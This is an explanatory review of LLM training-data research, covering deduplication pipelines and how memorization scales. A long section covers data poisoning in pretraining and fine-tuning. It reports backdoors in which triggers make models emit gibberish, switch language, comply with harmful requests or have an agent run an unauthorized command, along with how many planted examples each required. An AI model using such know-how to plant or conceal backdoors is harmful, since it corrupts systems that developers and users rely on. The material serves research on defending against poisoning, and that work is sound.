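The best-known test of this effect comes from *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024), which describes how Hugging Face built FineWeb, an open collection of English web text. The team started with about 36 trillion tokens of text that had already passed basic filters, taken from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. They first deduplicated all the snapshots together, from newest to oldest, so a page that the crawler had saved many times survived only in its newest snapshot. They then deduplicated each snapshot separately, which let the same page survive up to 96 times.

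The team trained models with 1.71 billion parameters on random samples of 350 billion tokens and averaged their scores on eight benchmarks. They used RefinedWeb, an earlier web dataset, for comparison. The third column of the table is derived from the token counts.

| Version | Tokens left | Share of an uncopied page, relative to no deduplication | Benchmark result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deduplication | 36 trillion | 1 | Far below RefinedWeb |
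| Each snapshot separately | 20 trillion | 1.8 | Matched RefinedWeb |
| All snapshots together | 4 trillion | 9 | Little better than no deduplication |

To find out why the global method, the most thorough one, did so poorly, the researchers looked at one of the oldest snapshots, from late 2013. The method had kept about 31 billion of the snapshot's tokens and removed about 460 billion. The researchers deduplicated the removed text on its own, which left 171 billion tokens, then trained one model on that text and another on the kept text. The model trained on the removed text scored higher. The kept text contained more advertisements, keyword lists and badly formatted pages.

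In *Regarding to the newly updated indexes*, a team member explained to a user, kimcando, that the text left in the oldest snapshot had to differ from every other document in the collection. Most of it was nonsensical or oddly formatted.

The oldest snapshots are an extreme case, however. A good page from 2013 that stayed online also appears in later snapshots, so the global method kept a newer copy and removed the 2013 one. The pages left in the old snapshots are therefore weak evidence of the quality of uncopied pages in a recent crawl.

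Hugging Face's *FineWeb* report suggests that deduplication helps mainly by removing clusters of hundreds of thousands of documents. Trimming clusters of fewer than about 100 may hurt, because it gives more weight to pages that match nothing else. The team expected better quality filters to reduce the problem. They also tried gentler global methods on the 20 trillion tokens, such as keeping one page per web address, which left 5.6 trillion, but all of these methods lowered the scores.

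The samples were small compared with the corpus, which favors the version with more copies. A sample of 350 billion tokens is 1.75% of 20 trillion, so a page with 100 copies would appear fewer than two times on average. The models benefited from seeing more long-lived pages, with little harm from repetition. A run over all 20 trillion tokens would include that page 100 times, which might make the separate method look worse.

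The ninefold gain in share comes from arithmetic, and the benchmarks measure general ability. Penedo and colleagues did not test whether their models learned more from the uncopied pages, such as more of the facts found only there.

### Copies as a sign of quality

Fang and colleagues separated the effect of favoring copied documents from the effect of repeating them. They used DCLM-baseline, a dataset of 3.8 trillion tokens containing the tenth of RefinedWeb-style text that a quality classifier scored highest. It still contains many duplicates. The team trained models with 7 billion parameters on 138 billion tokens each, the compute-optimal amount, and chose those tokens in four ways. The table gives average scores on 22 tasks and scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing scores about 25.

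| How the team chose the tokens | 22 tasks | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Random groups of duplicates, with every copy | 34.1 | 25.1 |
| Global deduplication, then a random sample | 41.7 | 28.5 |
| Random sample without further deduplication | 44.4 | 42.2 |
| One copy of each document with at least seven duplicates | 45.8 | 40.0 |

A random sample of under 4% of the dataset contains few repeats, whether or not the team deduplicated first, so the second and third rows differ mainly in which documents they include. Without deduplication, a document with ten copies is about ten times as likely to be included as a document with one, and the model trained on that sample scored higher. The fourth method discarded over 96% of the documents and still had the best average on the 22 tasks. The first row shows that the copies themselves are harmful when a model trains on all of them.

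The drop in score from deduplicating first varies a good deal. A model trained on a version of the dataset deduplicated with another team's software scored 43.6 on the 22 tasks, 0.8 below one trained on the random sample. At 12 billion parameters, the deduplicated version gave 53.3 on the 22 tasks and 56.8 on MMLU, compared with 55.0 and 58.3 for the random sample. The 14-point MMLU gap in the table may therefore be due to a 7-billion-parameter model having only just begun to do better than guessing.

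DCLM-baseline had also been through a quality filter, and Fang and colleagues found that filtering favors documents with copies. *FineWeb2* (2025), which extends FineWeb to over 1,000 languages, deduplicated each language and recorded how many documents each cluster had contained before applying quality filters. In French, the filters rejected both uncopied pages and the most heavily copied pages more often than average. They rejected pages with a moderate number of copies least often. Most of the other languages its developers checked showed a similar pattern.

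This is direct evidence about uncopied text, although it concerns rejection rates and not what a model learns. It means that filtering reverses some of the gain in share that uncopied pages get from deduplication. Uncopied pages vary widely around the average, and a well-written page with an obscure fact may pass easily.

### Repeating good documents or adding weaker ones

After removing the copies, a developer can choose how many times each document appears. Fang and colleagues tested several ways of setting that number. They ranked each document by its classifier score and by its original number of copies, and used the worse of the two ranks.

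Repeating documents had no advantage when there was enough good text to fill the training run. When all 3.8 trillion tokens were available, a model trained on one copy of each of the best documents scored 46.1 on the 22 tasks. Repeating documents up to four times, with more copies of better ones, gave a score of 46.0. Using four copies of each document in a smaller top group gave 44.6.

They then imitated a shortage by cutting the pool to 280 billion tokens, copies included, and ranking documents by classifier score alone. Even with as many different documents as possible, a run of 138 billion tokens had to repeat them about three times on average. That approach scored 40.4, as did training on five copies of each of the best documents. Giving better documents more copies, up to five, scored 41.2. This small gain suggests that under a shortage, another copy of a good document can help more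 than the first copy of a poor one.

The team found the same for whole datasets. Ten passes over DCLM-baseline produced better models than one pass over the set it was filtered from, which is ten times larger, provided the ten passes used stronger weight decay, a setting that discourages overfitting. Both plans use the same number of training tokens, but in one pass over the larger set the model sees a rare document once. In ten passes over the filtered set, it sees that document ten times if the classifier ranks it in the top tenth and never if it doesn't.

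### Recent pipelines choose the repetition

Some recent pipelines deduplicate thoroughly and then repeat selected documents. The web data for *K2-V2* comes from TxT360, a collection that combines 99 Common Crawl snapshots with curated sources such as Wikipedia and court opinions. Exact matching cut it from 48.83 billion entries to 40.21 billion. Near-deduplication then left about 6.4 billion web documents, which make up nearly all of the collection. The two steps raised the share of a page with no copies roughly sevenfold, measured by number of documents.

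Upsampling then reverses part of that gain. In *TxT360*, Tang, Ranjan and colleagues (2024) advise against training on the deduplicated collection as it stands. Their recipe expands it from about 5 trillion tokens to more than 15 trillion by repeating documents that originally had copies. If a page that had no copies still appears only once, its share of the collection falls to about a third of what it was before upsampling.

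The K2 team published its training mix broken down by how many copies each page had before deduplication. Pages with no duplicates make up 47% of the ordinary web text and 21% of a higher-quality web subset. Dividing out the published weights suggests that, without upsampling, these pages would have made up about three quarters of the ordinary web text. Pages with more than 1,000 copies get the largest weight, but so few remain after deduplication that they make up less than 0.01% of the training mix.

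*FineWeb2* criticizes these weights because they favor the most-copied pages, which its filters reject more often. It instead sets weights by rejection rate, which generally improved benchmark scores. The cluster size with the lowest rejection rate gets a weight of 10, any size with an above-average rate gets 1, and the rest fall in between. In French, this leaves uncopied pages with a weight of 1. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a collection of European Portuguese web pages, gives larger clusters more weight up to a cap, and stores the weights alongside the documents so model developers can decide whether to use them.

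Reflection's pipeline for Beam, described in November 2026, repeats English web pages according to their quality score, not their number of copies. The team divided the deduplicated pages into 20 quality tiers and kept the top nine, which hold 45% of the tokens. The best pages appear about twice, and the average is about 1.5 times. In smaller experiments, this schedule reached the same result with roughly 10% less computation than sampling the nine tiers evenly. The pipeline doesn't directly penalize a page for having no copies, but it drops any page that scores below the ninth tier.

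### Which copy survives

When copies are identical, the choice of which one to keep doesn't change the text. For example, Reflection prefers the copy of a code file from the repository with more stars and forks, but the code is the same in each. The choice can matter for near-duplicates, because the version kept may lack a detail that appeared in the others.

| Pipeline | Version kept from a cluster of near-duplicates |
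|---|---|
| FineWeb | One at random |
| Olmo 3 | The most recent by crawl date |
| K2-V2 | Curated sources before web crawls, and newer before older |
| Beam | The highest-ranked by source, then by quality |

The K2 team noticed that small clusters often contain successive versions of one page, such as a staff list updated over the years. Suppose a cluster has ten versions of a staff list and a former employee appears only in the three oldest. Choosing one version at random keeps the name 30% of the time. The rule that Ettinger and colleagues used for Olmo 3 keeps the newest version, so it always loses the name but would always keep a recent correction. Under Beam's rule, a rare detail survives only if it appears on the highest-ranked page.

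If v of the m versions in a cluster contain a detail, keeping one version at random preserves the detail with probability v/m. The detail's expected share of the cluster is still v/m, but its actual share becomes either 0 or 1.

The matching rules determine which passages count as copies of each other. Wang and colleagues replace numbers with placeholders before comparing passages of ordinary text, so passages that differ only in a year or price count as copies. Their software keeps the first copies in order of document ID. Suppose 33 documents contain the same 600-character passage, except that one gives a different year. The software aims to keep one passage, so the unusual year has about a 3% chance of being kept if the IDs are unrelated to the content.

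Loose matching can also remove a page that is not really a copy. With FineWeb's settings, two pages that share half of their distinct five-word sequences have about a 5% chance of counting as duplicates, and a page built on a common template has many chances to be matched this way. FineWeb also links matches in chains, so it can remove a page because it resembles a second page that resembles the one kept. The Olmo 3 team reduced such errors by checking the similarity of every pair in clusters of fewer than 500 documents. Reflection checks most pairs by edit distance, but to save time it skips the full check for some very repetitive clusters and very long documents, and accepts some wrong deletions as a result.

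These survival odds follow from the pipelines' rules. The studies behind the pipelines did not add rare variants to the data and count how many reached the model, or test what the model learned from them.

Upsampling after deduplication repeats only the version that was kept. K2-V2 gives a web cluster of ten documents a weight of 5, so the model would train on the newest staff list five times and never on the former employee's name, which appeared in three of the ten original versions. Because the five copies are identical, they would also increase memorization of the surviving wording more than five slightly different versions would.

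## Is it the number of poisoned examples that matters, or their share?

Data poisoning means planting text in a training set to change how a model behaves. Researchers studying it in pretraining used to describe the amount of planted text as a percentage of the data. Experiments since 2025 suggest that, for the models and datasets tested so far, the number of planted examples predicts whether a backdoor works better than their percentage does. Clean data still affects the result, mostly by changing whether the behavior stays tied to its trigger.

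### The percentage assumption

If an attacker needs to poison a fixed percentage of the data, large models are safer than small ones because they train on more text. One well-known experiment poisoned 0.1% of the training data. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model with 600 million parameters trains on 12 billion tokens, so 0.1% is 12 million tokens, or about 7,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. For a model with 13 billion parameters, it is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents. Few attackers could get that much text into a training set.

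The experiment behind the 0.1% figure could not test this reasoning because, as Souly and colleagues point out, it used the same amount of training text for every model size. A given percentage of poisoned documents was therefore the same number of documents for every model, so the results fit either explanation.

### 250 documents at every size

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* held the number of poisoned documents fixed while their share of the training data fell. The researchers trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on compute-optimal amounts of text, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double those amounts. They tested each of these eight setups with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random through the data. They ran each combination three times, for a total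 of 72 models.

The planted documents taught a model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and to write normally otherwise. The team had each model continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity (unpredictability) of the continuations. A rise of more than 50 meant the text was visibly degraded.

The backdoor failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every size with 250, when perplexity rose by more than 200 by the end of training. At 1,680 tokens each, the 250 documents came to 420,000 tokens. The largest model had 13 billion parameters and trained on 20 tokens per parameter, or 260 billion tokens, so the poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of its training data. The table repeats the calculation for each setup.

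| Parameters | Amount of data | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | Half | 6 billion | 0.0070% |
| 600 million | Compute-optimal | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 600 million | Double | 24 billion | 0.0018% |
| 2 billion | Half | 20 billion | 0.0021% |
| 2 billion | Compute-optimal | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 2 billion | Double | 80 billion | 0.0005% |
| 7 billion | Compute-optimal | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
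| 13 billion | Compute-optimal | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

250 poisoned documents were enough in every dataset, although their share of the data varied more than fortyfold. 100 documents failed in the smallest dataset, even though their share there (0.0028%) was higher than that of 250 documents in the largest. This would not have happened if a fixed share decided the outcome.

Charts from the AI company Anthropic, which took part in the study, show when the backdoor appeared during training. In the 600-million-parameter model, perplexity began to rise after roughly 150 to 250 planted documents, regardless of how much clean text the model trained on. In the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, it began to rise after about 100 to 125. The runs with 100 documents apparently ended just before the backdoor would have appeared. With 250 documents, the effect was also weakest in the smallest model,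 where perplexity rose by about 240, compared with 400 to 500 in the two largest. With 500 documents, this gap disappeared.

Comparing models of different sizes can't separate the effect of parameters from that of clean text, because the larger models had more of both. Clean text might dilute the planted documents while a larger model learns more from each one, and the two effects could roughly cancel. The runs with half and double the data at a given model size avoid this problem, but they change the poisoned share only fourfold. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that clean data may slightly weaken the effect of the poisoned documents.

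### Changing the share directly

The team's next experiments all used the same Pythia model, which has 6.9 billion parameters. They resumed its training from a checkpoint halfway through the original run and planted examples that made it switch from English to German after a trigger. The share of planted examples ranged from 0.1% to 5% across runs. After the same number of planted examples, runs with different shares had similar attack success rates, even though the low-share runs had trained on far more clean text by then.

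Training proceeds in batches, and the model's parameters change once after each batch. The researchers varied how many batches contained planted examples and what share of those batches they made up. The frequency of planted batches made little difference to the total number of planted examples the model needed, but it needed more when they made up 50% of a batch than when they made up 10%.

They also tested whether clean text early in training protects a model. They took Pythia checkpoints from after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches and trained all three at the same learning rate on batches containing only planted text. Each had a high attack success rate after four such batches, though the last checkpoint had seen four times as much clean text as the first.

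For fine-tuning, the team used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of planted examples needed. The researchers summarized the results with a fitted formula, where k is the number of planted examples and n is the size of the dataset:

attack success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^k)

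By this formula, reaching 80% takes about 30 planted examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The share falls from 3% to 0.034%, while the count rises by about an eighth. Souly and colleagues caution that many other formulas would fit the same data.

This experiment's result may not apply to all clean data, because the extra examples were harmless instructions unrelated to the backdoor. The clean examples most similar to the planted ones were harmful requests without the trigger, followed by refusals, and there were always as many of these as planted examples. Increasing their number a hundredfold might have had a different effect.

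Results were similar for GPT-3.5-turbo with the language-switching backdoor. Success rates passed 80% with 50 to 90 planted examples in datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000, though the team ran most settings only once for the largest dataset. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) tested a backdoor that made models agree to requests, using 5 to 250 planted examples in datasets of 1,000 to 10,000. The agreement rate approached 100% at between 20 and 50 planted examples.

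### A higher threshold for an agent

Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, tested a more complicated behavior. Their model was a 4-billion-parameter agent that completes tasks by running commands. The backdoor made it add an unauthorized command when a certain condition held. In 161 fine-tuning runs, they varied the planted examples from 25 to 3,181 and the clean examples from 795 to 3,181. They counted the backdoor as installed if it appeared on at least 90% of prompts with the trigger.

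No run with fewer than 750 planted examples installed the backdoor, even though 750 made up 49% of the smallest dataset. Installation became common from about 1,000 planted examples. So a large share of planted examples did not make up for a small number of them.

Pallakonda and colleagues also grouped the runs by share:

| Planted share of the data | Runs with the backdoor installed |
|---|---|
| 0–15% | 0 of 18 |
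| 15–25% | 2 of 29 |
| 25–35% | 22 of 48 |
| 35–45% | 6 of 17 |
| 45–55% | 12 of 25 |
| 55–65% | 17 of 20 |
| 65–100% | 4 of 4 |

They see no steady trend in these figures, citing the dip between 35% and 45%. That dip is small enough to be chance, and the success rate otherwise rises with the share. But runs with a larger share also tend to have more planted examples, so the count could produce the same pattern. The minimum of 750 is better evidence than this table that the count matters. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold in the experiment, so the share could still have a modest effect.

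The threshold is also not perfectly sharp, so a count above it makes installation likely but not certain. Four runs with 2,000 planted and 2,386 clean examples differed only in their random seed, yet their attack success rates were 23%, 89%, 99.6% and 99.7%.

### Clean data and the trigger

In these runs, the balance of planted and clean examples clearly affected how often backdoors appeared without the trigger. Of the 36 installed backdoors where planted examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 appeared on at most 2% of prompts without the trigger. Of the 27 where planted examples were the majority, only seven met that threshold. The others often ran the unauthorized command on ordinary requests, which makes a backdoor easy to notice. The median model with an installed backdoor ran the command on 94% of ordinary prompts with 795 clean examples, and on 0.3% with 3,181.

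Clean examples seem to teach the model when not to show the behavior, and in some cases a model does not learn the behavior at all without them. In one experiment, *Homeopathic Learning* fine-tuned a model on 5,000 lists of numbers written by a copy of itself that had been told to answer in German. The lists contained no German, but every prompt that requested a list included a particular name. The fine-tuned model never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists, requested without the name, the model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt contained the name. When they instead used twenty times as many planted lists and no clean ones, it answered in German at most 4% of the time.

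In that experiment, neither a high count nor a share of 100% was enough. The case is unusual because the planted text did not display the behavior it taught, but it does show that we can't conclude from the results of Souly and colleagues that clean data makes no difference.

### Larger models often need fewer examples

Several studies have examined whether model size changes the number of poisoned examples needed. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune models to label prompts as malicious or harmless. LoRA trains a small set of added parameters, called an adapter, and leaves the original model unchanged. The backdoor made the model label malicious prompts as harmless when a trigger phrase came before them.

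| Planted examples | Attack success, 1.5 billion parameters | Attack success, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 26% |
| 10 | 2% | 85% |
| 15 | 31% | 96% |
| 25 | 100% | 100% |

Lelle found that the backdoor became reliable at 23 examples in the smaller model and 15 in the larger. He tested no counts between 10 and 15, so the threshold for the larger model could be anywhere from 11 to 15. Some figures in the table come from a single run.

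Every run in this study used the same 546 clean examples, so the number of poisoned examples and their share rose together, and the results can't show which one matters. They do show that the threshold depends on more than model size. With 25 poisoned examples, halving the size of the adapter in the smaller model cut the average success rate from 100% to 53%, and a different trigger phrase cut it to 79%. In a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, 25 examples gave success rates of roughly 90% in two runs and 30% in a third.

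In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 models from eight families, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They trained each model for five epochs on 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 were harmful. Larger models picked up more of the harmful behavior in two of the three tests, those for answering harmful requests and for political bias. The third test, the only one with a backdoor, showed a trend in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.13).

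In one model family, Gemma 2, larger versions were instead less susceptible. When Bowen and colleagues left it out, the relation between size and susceptibility became significant in all three tests by the end of training. This is weak evidence because they dropped the family after seeing its results, but the wider pattern fits Lelle's.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) kept both the number and the share of poisoned examples constant and varied the model's size. They pretrained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens each, with 0.1% planted text, then turned each model into an agent that runs commands. The backdoor made the agent run an attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 13.1% of prompts at 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion.

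These results suggest that the effects of model size and dilution may have partly cancelled out in the main experiment by Souly and colleagues. If so, the count stayed near 250 documents partly because developers train larger models on more data. This is probably not the whole explanation, given the tests that changed the share of poisoned examples in a single model.

The size trend does not hold for every backdoor, either. In *ToxScreen* (2026), a backdoor that shifted the sentiment of answers worked in models with 1, 4, 8 and 12 billion parameters but failed completely in those with 7 and 70 billion. Another backdoor, which caused wrong classifications, worked almost perfectly in the smallest models but only 2% to 15% of the time in Llama-3.1-8B.

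### Why the count might decide

After each batch, the training software takes a gradient step, which means it calculates how to change the model's parameters to make that batch more predictable and moves them slightly in that direction. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive gradient steps on planted text to learn the behavior.

A simplified calculation shows how this could make the share unimportant. Suppose each step on planted text strengthens the link between trigger and behavior by g, and each step on clean text weakens it by c. After k planted steps and m clean steps, the strength is kg − mc. If the behavior appears above some strength T, the model needs

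k > (T + mc) / g

Clean text seldom contains an unusual trigger, so c is close to zero and the condition becomes k > T/g, a fixed number of steps however much clean text surrounds them. If clean text contradicts the planted pattern, c is larger and the required number of steps grows with m. In a very long run, the condition approaches k/m > c/g, a fixed ratio of planted to clean text. The same process can therefore make either the number of poisoned examples or their share matter, depending on how much the rest of the data opposes the pattern.

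The batch-density result fits this explanation. A hundred planted examples influence a hundred training steps if each is in a separate batch, but only two steps if they are packed into two batches. Documents scattered through a long pretraining run rarely share a batch. With Pythia's batches of about 2.1 million tokens, a run of 260 billion tokens takes about 124,000 steps, so almost all of 250 scattered documents would fall in different steps. Packing many planted examples into each batch may also help explain the high threshold in *SilentCall*, where 750 of them made up between 19% and 49% of the data and each step included many.

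The learning rate also affects how many planted examples are needed. When Souly and colleagues lowered it by a factor of 16 for GPT-3.5-turbo, the number needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90. Increasing the clean data a hundredfold changed that number far less.

But the number of steps cannot be the whole explanation. The Pythia checkpoints learned the language switch in four steps when the batches contained only planted text. Those four batches held 4,096 sequences, so a model evidently learns more from a step full of planted text than from a step with one planted example, though it learns less per example. Souly and colleagues present the step-count explanation as a hypothesis and have not tested it separately.

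### How far the result extends

The number of poisoned examples needed for a backdoor varies widely between experiments. The table shows roughly how many it took for each backdoor to become reliable, by each study's own standard. In experiments that repeated the training data, there were more exposures than examples.

| Study and behavior | Parameters | Planted examples | Exposures |
|---|---|---|---|
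| Souly and colleagues, gibberish | 600 million to 13 billion | Over 100, at most 250 | Same |
| Souly and colleagues, change of language | Undisclosed (GPT-3.5) | 50 to 90 | Same |
| Lelle, wrong label | 1.5 billion | 23 | About 130 |
| Lelle, wrong label | 7 billion | 15 | About 86 |
| Pallakonda and colleagues, unauthorized command | 4 billion | 750 to 1,000 | 1,500 to 2,000 |

Only the first row concerns pretraining from scratch. The count of 250 therefore applies to one behavior under one training method, and developers could not use it as a general safety limit. The agent backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted in pretraining took up 100 million tokens at the 0.1% rate, about 240 times as much text as the 250 documents. They measured it after post-training, which is a harder test. Their largest model still showed the behavior occasionally with about 500,000 planted tokens, close to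 the 420,000 in the gibberish experiment. With equal amounts of planted text, one trigger worked on 92.7% of prompts in that model and another on only 10.5%.

The counts include only poisoned documents that reach the model. Souly and colleagues put their poisoned documents directly into the training data, so an attacker posting on the web would need enough extra pages to replace those that filters remove. Even if the model learns a backdoor, it may fade during later training on clean data.

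The largest model in the pretraining experiments had 13 billion parameters, and Anthropic notes that the pattern may not continue at larger sizes or for more harmful behaviors. The models trained from scratch in the main experiment also saw at most 40 tokens per parameter. Huang and colleagues found a median of 1,040 for models of 1 to 10 billion parameters. At that ratio, 250 poisoned documents would make up a share of the training data at least 26 times smaller than they did in any run of the same-sized model that Souly and colleagues tested. If each training step on clean text slightly weakened the poison's effect, the weakening would also have many more steps to add up.

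## When does more clean data dilute a rare text?

Adding clean text to a training run lowers the share of every rare text already in it. This made little difference in the backdoor experiments, but it does matter for memorization. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) found that, with the same number of copies, models memorized texts less well when the training set was five times as large. The two results, which both came out in October 2025, conflict less than they first seem to.

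### The Hubble experiment

Wei and colleagues trained eight models, one for each combination of two sizes (1 or 8 billion parameters), two amounts of text (100 or 500 billion tokens) and two versions of that text. One version was ordinary web text from DCLM-baseline, and the other was the same web text with extra texts inserted. The smaller training set was the first fifth of the larger one, so the longer runs added more text of the same kind.

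The inserted texts represent material a developer might not want a model to memorize. They include 1,000-character passages from books and recent Wikipedia articles, biographies of invented people, openings of court cases, chat logs, and questions from standard tests. The researchers randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. To keep these counts accurate, they also removed 7,540 web documents that matched an inserted text.

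In a natural corpus, the most-copied texts may also be the easiest to learn, but the random assignment removes that link. The texts with no copies show how much a model can guess.

The copies totaled 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08% of the small corpus and 0.016% of the large one. A text with 16 copies appeared about once every 3,000 training steps in the short runs and once every 15,000 in the long ones.

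### Memorization at the same number of copies

The main comparison uses the models with 8 billion parameters. With the same number of copies of a text in the training data, the model trained on 500 billion tokens memorized less than the one trained on 100 billion. This was true on nearly all the tests, whether the text was a passage, personal information or a test question.

In the small corpus, even a few copies of a text had an effect. A single copy of a test question raised accuracy on three of the tests. Four copies of a Wikipedia passage measurably raised the probability that the larger model assigned to it, although exact recitation began to increase only at 16 copies. With 16 copies of a biography, that model could pick out a missing detail with almost 100% accuracy when given the surrounding text. It was harder to recover information from chat logs, where the best method after 64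 copies matched a description of a person to the right username 34% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

The results for test questions are harder to interpret because a model that trains for longer also gets better at questions it has never seen. Hubble's larger model scored 28.0% on the MMLU exam after 100 billion tokens and 53.9% after 500 billion, so inserted answers had less room to improve the second score. Biographies largely avoid this problem, since a model learns very little about an invented person's email address from more web text.

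Wei and colleagues conclude that a text's frequency relative to the size of the corpus determines how well a model memorizes it. A comparison at equal copy counts supports the weaker claim that relative frequency matters. If relative frequency alone mattered, a model would memorize a text with 80 copies in the large corpus as well as one with 16 copies in the small corpus. The experiment did not include 80 copies, so it did not test this prediction.

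The team recommends dilution to protect sensitive text. This works only if the added data contains no more copies of that text, and a larger crawl may contain some.

### Can model growth hide dilution?

Hubble varies the amount of text while keeping model size fixed. In the main backdoor runs, model size and the amount of text grew together, so their effects may have partly cancelled out.

Hubble also shows how much model size matters. The table gives scores for models trained on 500 billion tokens, using a simple membership test based on each text's probability. A score of 0.5 is again chance.

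| Copies | Book passages, 1B | Book passages, 8B | Biographies, 1B | Biographies, 8B | MMLU questions, 1B | MMLU questions, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| 64 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

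The larger model's scores at 4 and 16 copies are close to the smaller model's at 16 and 64. Having about seven times as many parameters therefore had roughly the same effect on scores as having four times as many copies.

The backdoor models ranged from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, a 22-fold increase. If the same relation held for backdoors, that growth alone would cut the number of planted documents needed by a factor of about nine. The extra clean text could then have raised the number by the same factor, keeping it constant at 250.

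Souly and colleagues' runs with half and double the usual data limit how far this explanation can go. These runs varied the clean text fourfold without changing the model. If a 22-fold increase in text raised the number of documents needed ninefold, a fourfold increase should raise it about 2.7-fold. But 100 documents failed even with half the data, and 250 worked even with double, so the number needed rose less than 2.5-fold. This narrowly rules out an effect as large as the ninefold rise implies, although the 22-fold and ninefold figures come from a different kind of learning. Clean text could still have a smaller effect.

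Hubble's fivefold change in data is only slightly larger than the fourfold change between the half-data and double-data runs. Its 8-billion-parameter models also trained for a similar length relative to their size, at 12 and 60 tokens per parameter, compared with 10 to 40 in those runs. The extra text weakened memorization in Hubble but left the backdoor working in the other runs, so model growth cannot fully explain the difference.

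Dataset size also matters very little in the formulas that Souly and colleagues fitted to their other experiments. The formula for Pythia's pretraining does not include it. For the two fine-tuned models, the number of planted examples needed grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of dataset size. By the Llama formula, even a dataset of a trillion examples would need only about 39 planted examples for an 80% success rate, although the largest dataset the team tested had 100,000 examples.

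### A shared pattern

Another difference is that each Hubble text is unique, while the planted documents in a backdoor experiment all train the model to give the same response to the same trigger, even though the rest of their text varies.

Hubble shows, partly by accident, that models can combine what they learn from different texts. One of the inserted tests, ELLie, asks about sentences with words left out. Many of its questions begin with the same sentence, but the random assignment gave them different numbers of copies. Models trained without the insertions got almost no questions right, while models trained with them got more than half right even among the questions that were never inserted, so the test could not be used to study dilution. Training on some of the invented biographies also made unseen biographies from the same template more probable.

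This doesn't always happen. The WinoGrande test consists of pairs of nearly identical sentences with opposite answers. After training on one sentence from a pair, the models did worse on the other than on unrelated unseen sentences. Wei and colleagues also replaced the exact copies of MMLU questions with a different paraphrase each time. Models of both sizes then did no better than chance on the original questions.

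Paraphrased biographies worked better. Given the rest of the biography, the larger model picked the right detail 89% of the time, compared with 100% after training on exact copies. Given only the person's name, it did better after training on many paraphrases than on many exact copies. The smaller model could not produce the details in its own text after training on paraphrases. Kazdan and colleagues suggest that the models differ because texts change a small model's parameters in similar ways if they share words, but change a more capable model's parameters in similar ways if they share a meaning.

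A shared pattern explains why 250 different documents can act as 250 exposures to the same thing. It does not explain why clean text fails to dilute them, because 256 copies of one passage are also exposures to the same thing, and clean text does dilute those. To explain the difference, we also have to assume that ordinary text interferes more with a memorized passage than with a backdoor. This is plausible because a passage, unlike a trigger, consists of common words that the model keeps learning to continue in other ways as it trains on ordinary text. But neither study put both kinds of text into the same training run, so the assumption is still a conjecture.

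### Pass marks and graded measures

The studies may disagree partly because they measured their results differently. Wei and colleagues measured how well the models had learned texts at six copy counts. In its main experiment, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* used three document counts and classed an attack as successful if it raised perplexity by a set amount. With 250 documents, perplexity rose by more than four times that amount, so the attack would still have counted as a success if clean text had removed three quarters of the effect.

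Hubble's results would also look constant under a test like this. In the table, model size makes a large difference at 16 copies, but testing only one copy and 256 copies would not show it, because both models score close to chance at one copy and perfectly at 256. The 250 documents in the backdoor study are close to Hubble's highest count, where even the smaller model, trained on the larger corpus, scores perfectly.

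Coarse measurement can't explain the Pythia result, however, because there the researchers followed the attack success rate as it rose.

### Forgetting between exposures

In the Pythia runs, the model was learning the backdoor for only a few hundred steps, while the Hubble runs lasted 48,000 and 238,500 steps. A simple calculation shows why this difference could matter.

Suppose each exposure to a text adds g to the strength of the model's memory of it, and each step on other text removes a small, constant fraction of that strength. Let t be the number of steps in which a memory fades to about 37% of its strength. With k exposures spread evenly over a run of n steps, the strength at the end is about

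strength = g × k × (t/n) × (1 − e^(−n/t))

If the run is much shorter than the fading time, the strength is close to g × k, so only the number of exposures matters. If the run is much longer, the last factor is close to 1 and the strength is about g × t × k/n, so it depends on the text's share of the run, k/n.

For example, a memory that fades over 50,000 steps would be about a third as strong after the longer of Hubble's two run lengths as after the shorter. If it faded over a million steps instead, it would be about 91% as strong.

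On this account, memorization depends on a passage's share of the training data because memorized passages fade quickly relative to the length of a Hubble run. Backdoors depend on the number of documents because they fade slowly relative to the length of the runs in which researchers have tested them. This fits Hubble's finding that models forget texts inserted only early in training, and it predicts that the number of documents needed for a backdoor would start to rise in a long enough run. It is also a conjecture, because the calculation treats memory as a single number and neither study measured the fading times of a passage and a backdoor side by side.

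### Damage to overall quality

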